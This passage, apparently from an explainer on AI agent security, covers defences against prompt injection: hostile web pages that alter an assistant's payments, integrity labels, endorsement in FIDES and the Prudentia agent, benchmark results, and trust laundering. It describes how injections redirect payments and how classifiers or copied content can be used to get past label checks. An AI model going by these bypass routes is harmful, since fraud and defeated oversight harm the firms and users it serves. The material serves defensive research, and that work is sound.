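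The effect on the action is a better measure, but it should be tested with hostile pages, because an attacker writes a page to have as much influence as possible. Suppose one page of this kind in 50 is hostile, and hostile pages change the payment in 80% of test runs. If every such change is a fraud, the probability of fraud is 0.80 × 0.02, or 1.6%. This is above the firm's limit of 0.5% for invoices, so the assistant should not pay. Tests with mostly ordinary pages might show a change in only 5% of runs, and using that rate would put the probability at 0.1%, below the limit.

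The software could instead measure the influence of the actual page by preparing the payment again without it. If the payment stays the same, the firm can use the version that the assistant prepared without the page, and needs no percentage. Costa and colleagues describe a similar method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which looks for the part of the context that influenced an answer and generates the answer again from that part alone, often with a less restrictive label.

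Small influences also add up. Twenty untrusted pages that each account for 5% of a text could together account for all of it, although none would exceed a 10% threshold.

A limit on the possible outcomes is more reliable, because it holds whatever the attacker writes. The yes-or-no answers in FIDES set such a limit. One answer lets an attacker choose between two outcomes, which is harmless if the question is whether to add a meeting to the calendar, but not if it is whether to pay €10,000. Twenty answers let the attacker pick one of about a million account numbers. A policy therefore has to depend on which outcomes an untrusted source could cause, and a percentage doesn't contain that information.

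### Endorsement by a person

Sometimes the firm has to act on outside data, so somebody must raise its trust level. Karunanidhi's untested quota for untrusted memories would let the assistant read such data but would not make it safe to act on. Endorsement means deliberately raising an integrity label, with authorisation, after a check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes it as treating selected data as trusted for a defined purpose. For example, the owner might phone the paper supplier and then endorse the new account number for payments to that supplier, while the rest of the mail stays untrusted.

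*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (February 2026) examines how endorsement can reduce the number of questions an agent has to ask. In its example, a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a sensitive action. The agent asks the user once if she endorses the email, rather than ten times if she approves each action separately.

The study's agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES. Its planner has access to the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that needs no approval. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why this is necessary and which actions will follow. It can then ask the user to endorse the content, or open it without endorsement and let the context become untrusted. If no sensitive action will follow, opening it without endorsement is better because the agent doesn't need to ask the user.

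The study measures autonomy in two ways, by the share of tasks that an agent completes without asking and by the total number of questions for all completed tasks. These are the results for AgentDojo's 97 tasks with the model o3-mini, averaged over five runs:

| Agent | Tasks completed without asking | Questions for all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every sensitive action | 24% | 48 |
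| Basic with labels, asks if a check fails | 36% | 32 |
| FIDES, asks if a check fails | 50% | 19 |
| Prudentia | 59% | about 17 |

Earlier tests measured the drawbacks of labels by comparing agents that could not ask anyone for approval with an unprotected agent that could do anything. But a firm that already requires approval for every payment would get fewer approval requests with labels than without them. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 questions, compared with 37 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73% versus 76%).

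In a second benchmark, WASP, agents comment or vote on posts on simulated websites. Prudentia completed these tasks without asking questions, and no attack succeeded. These tasks are the easiest case for isolation because the agent never has to read the untrusted posts to know what to do next.

No people took part in these tests. The study counts the questions and assumes that users would answer them correctly, so it measures how much work endorsement saves but not how safe it is. One wrong endorsement of the to-do list could make all ten actions unsafe. The user also has to judge the text before she sees what the agent will do with it, whereas an approval request shows her the actual payment. But someone who has to answer ten requests in a row may stop reading them.

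Software decides when Prudentia must ask the user, so an attacker can't suppress the question, but he may be able to influence what the user sees. The study recommends showing the labels and the origin of the data, and leaves the screen's design to future work. Users can't lower the confidentiality of a whole text in advance. They have to approve each disclosure separately, because whether someone may share private information depends on the situation.

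### Endorsement by software

Costa and colleagues mention that a system might raise a document's label after a prompt injection classifier finds nothing wrong, but they warn that relying on such detectors could weaken the guarantee. Detector A, for example, misses 20% of attacks. If every text it doesn't flag becomes trusted, those attacks get a trusted label and pass later label checks. An injection classifier would probably also pass the supplier's mail, because it contains no instructions.

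A narrower check can be much safer. The software could compare the account number in an invoice with the numbers that an employee has already confirmed, and endorse the number only if it matches one of them. An attacker can't get around this comparison by rewording the mail. The check works for regular suppliers, but a new account number still needs another kind of check.

A valid signature can support an endorsement, for example when a known maintainer has signed a change to a program. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns against automatically raising trust because a signature is valid, since signed text can still be wrong or unsafe.

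### Independent support

Support from other sources can also raise trust in a claim. Under Louck's 2026 result on laundering, a system must permanently record where content came from when it writes that content, and may later raise trust in the content only if it has independent support.

Recording the origin early prevents the laundering described above. If the software records the note's origin on Monday, a trusted tool that copies the note on Wednesday can't raise the note's trust.

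Requiring independent support keeps an agent from counting its own copies of a claim as evidence for it. By Thursday, the new account number may appear in the mail, the assistant's note, a weekly summary and a draft payment, but the provenance graph shows that the mail is the only source.

The graph can't show that one attacker wrote both the mail and a web page with the same account number. The firm therefore needs support from a source that the attacker is unlikely to control, as in the earlier example of the fifty web pages. It should raise trust only in the claim that this source confirms, because a letter confirming the account number doesn't make the rest of the mail trustworthy.

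The firm may have no second source for a new account number until it asks for one. The owner can phone the supplier, but she should use the telephone number in the firm's records. If she calls the number in Monday's mail, the attacker may answer and confirm his own account.
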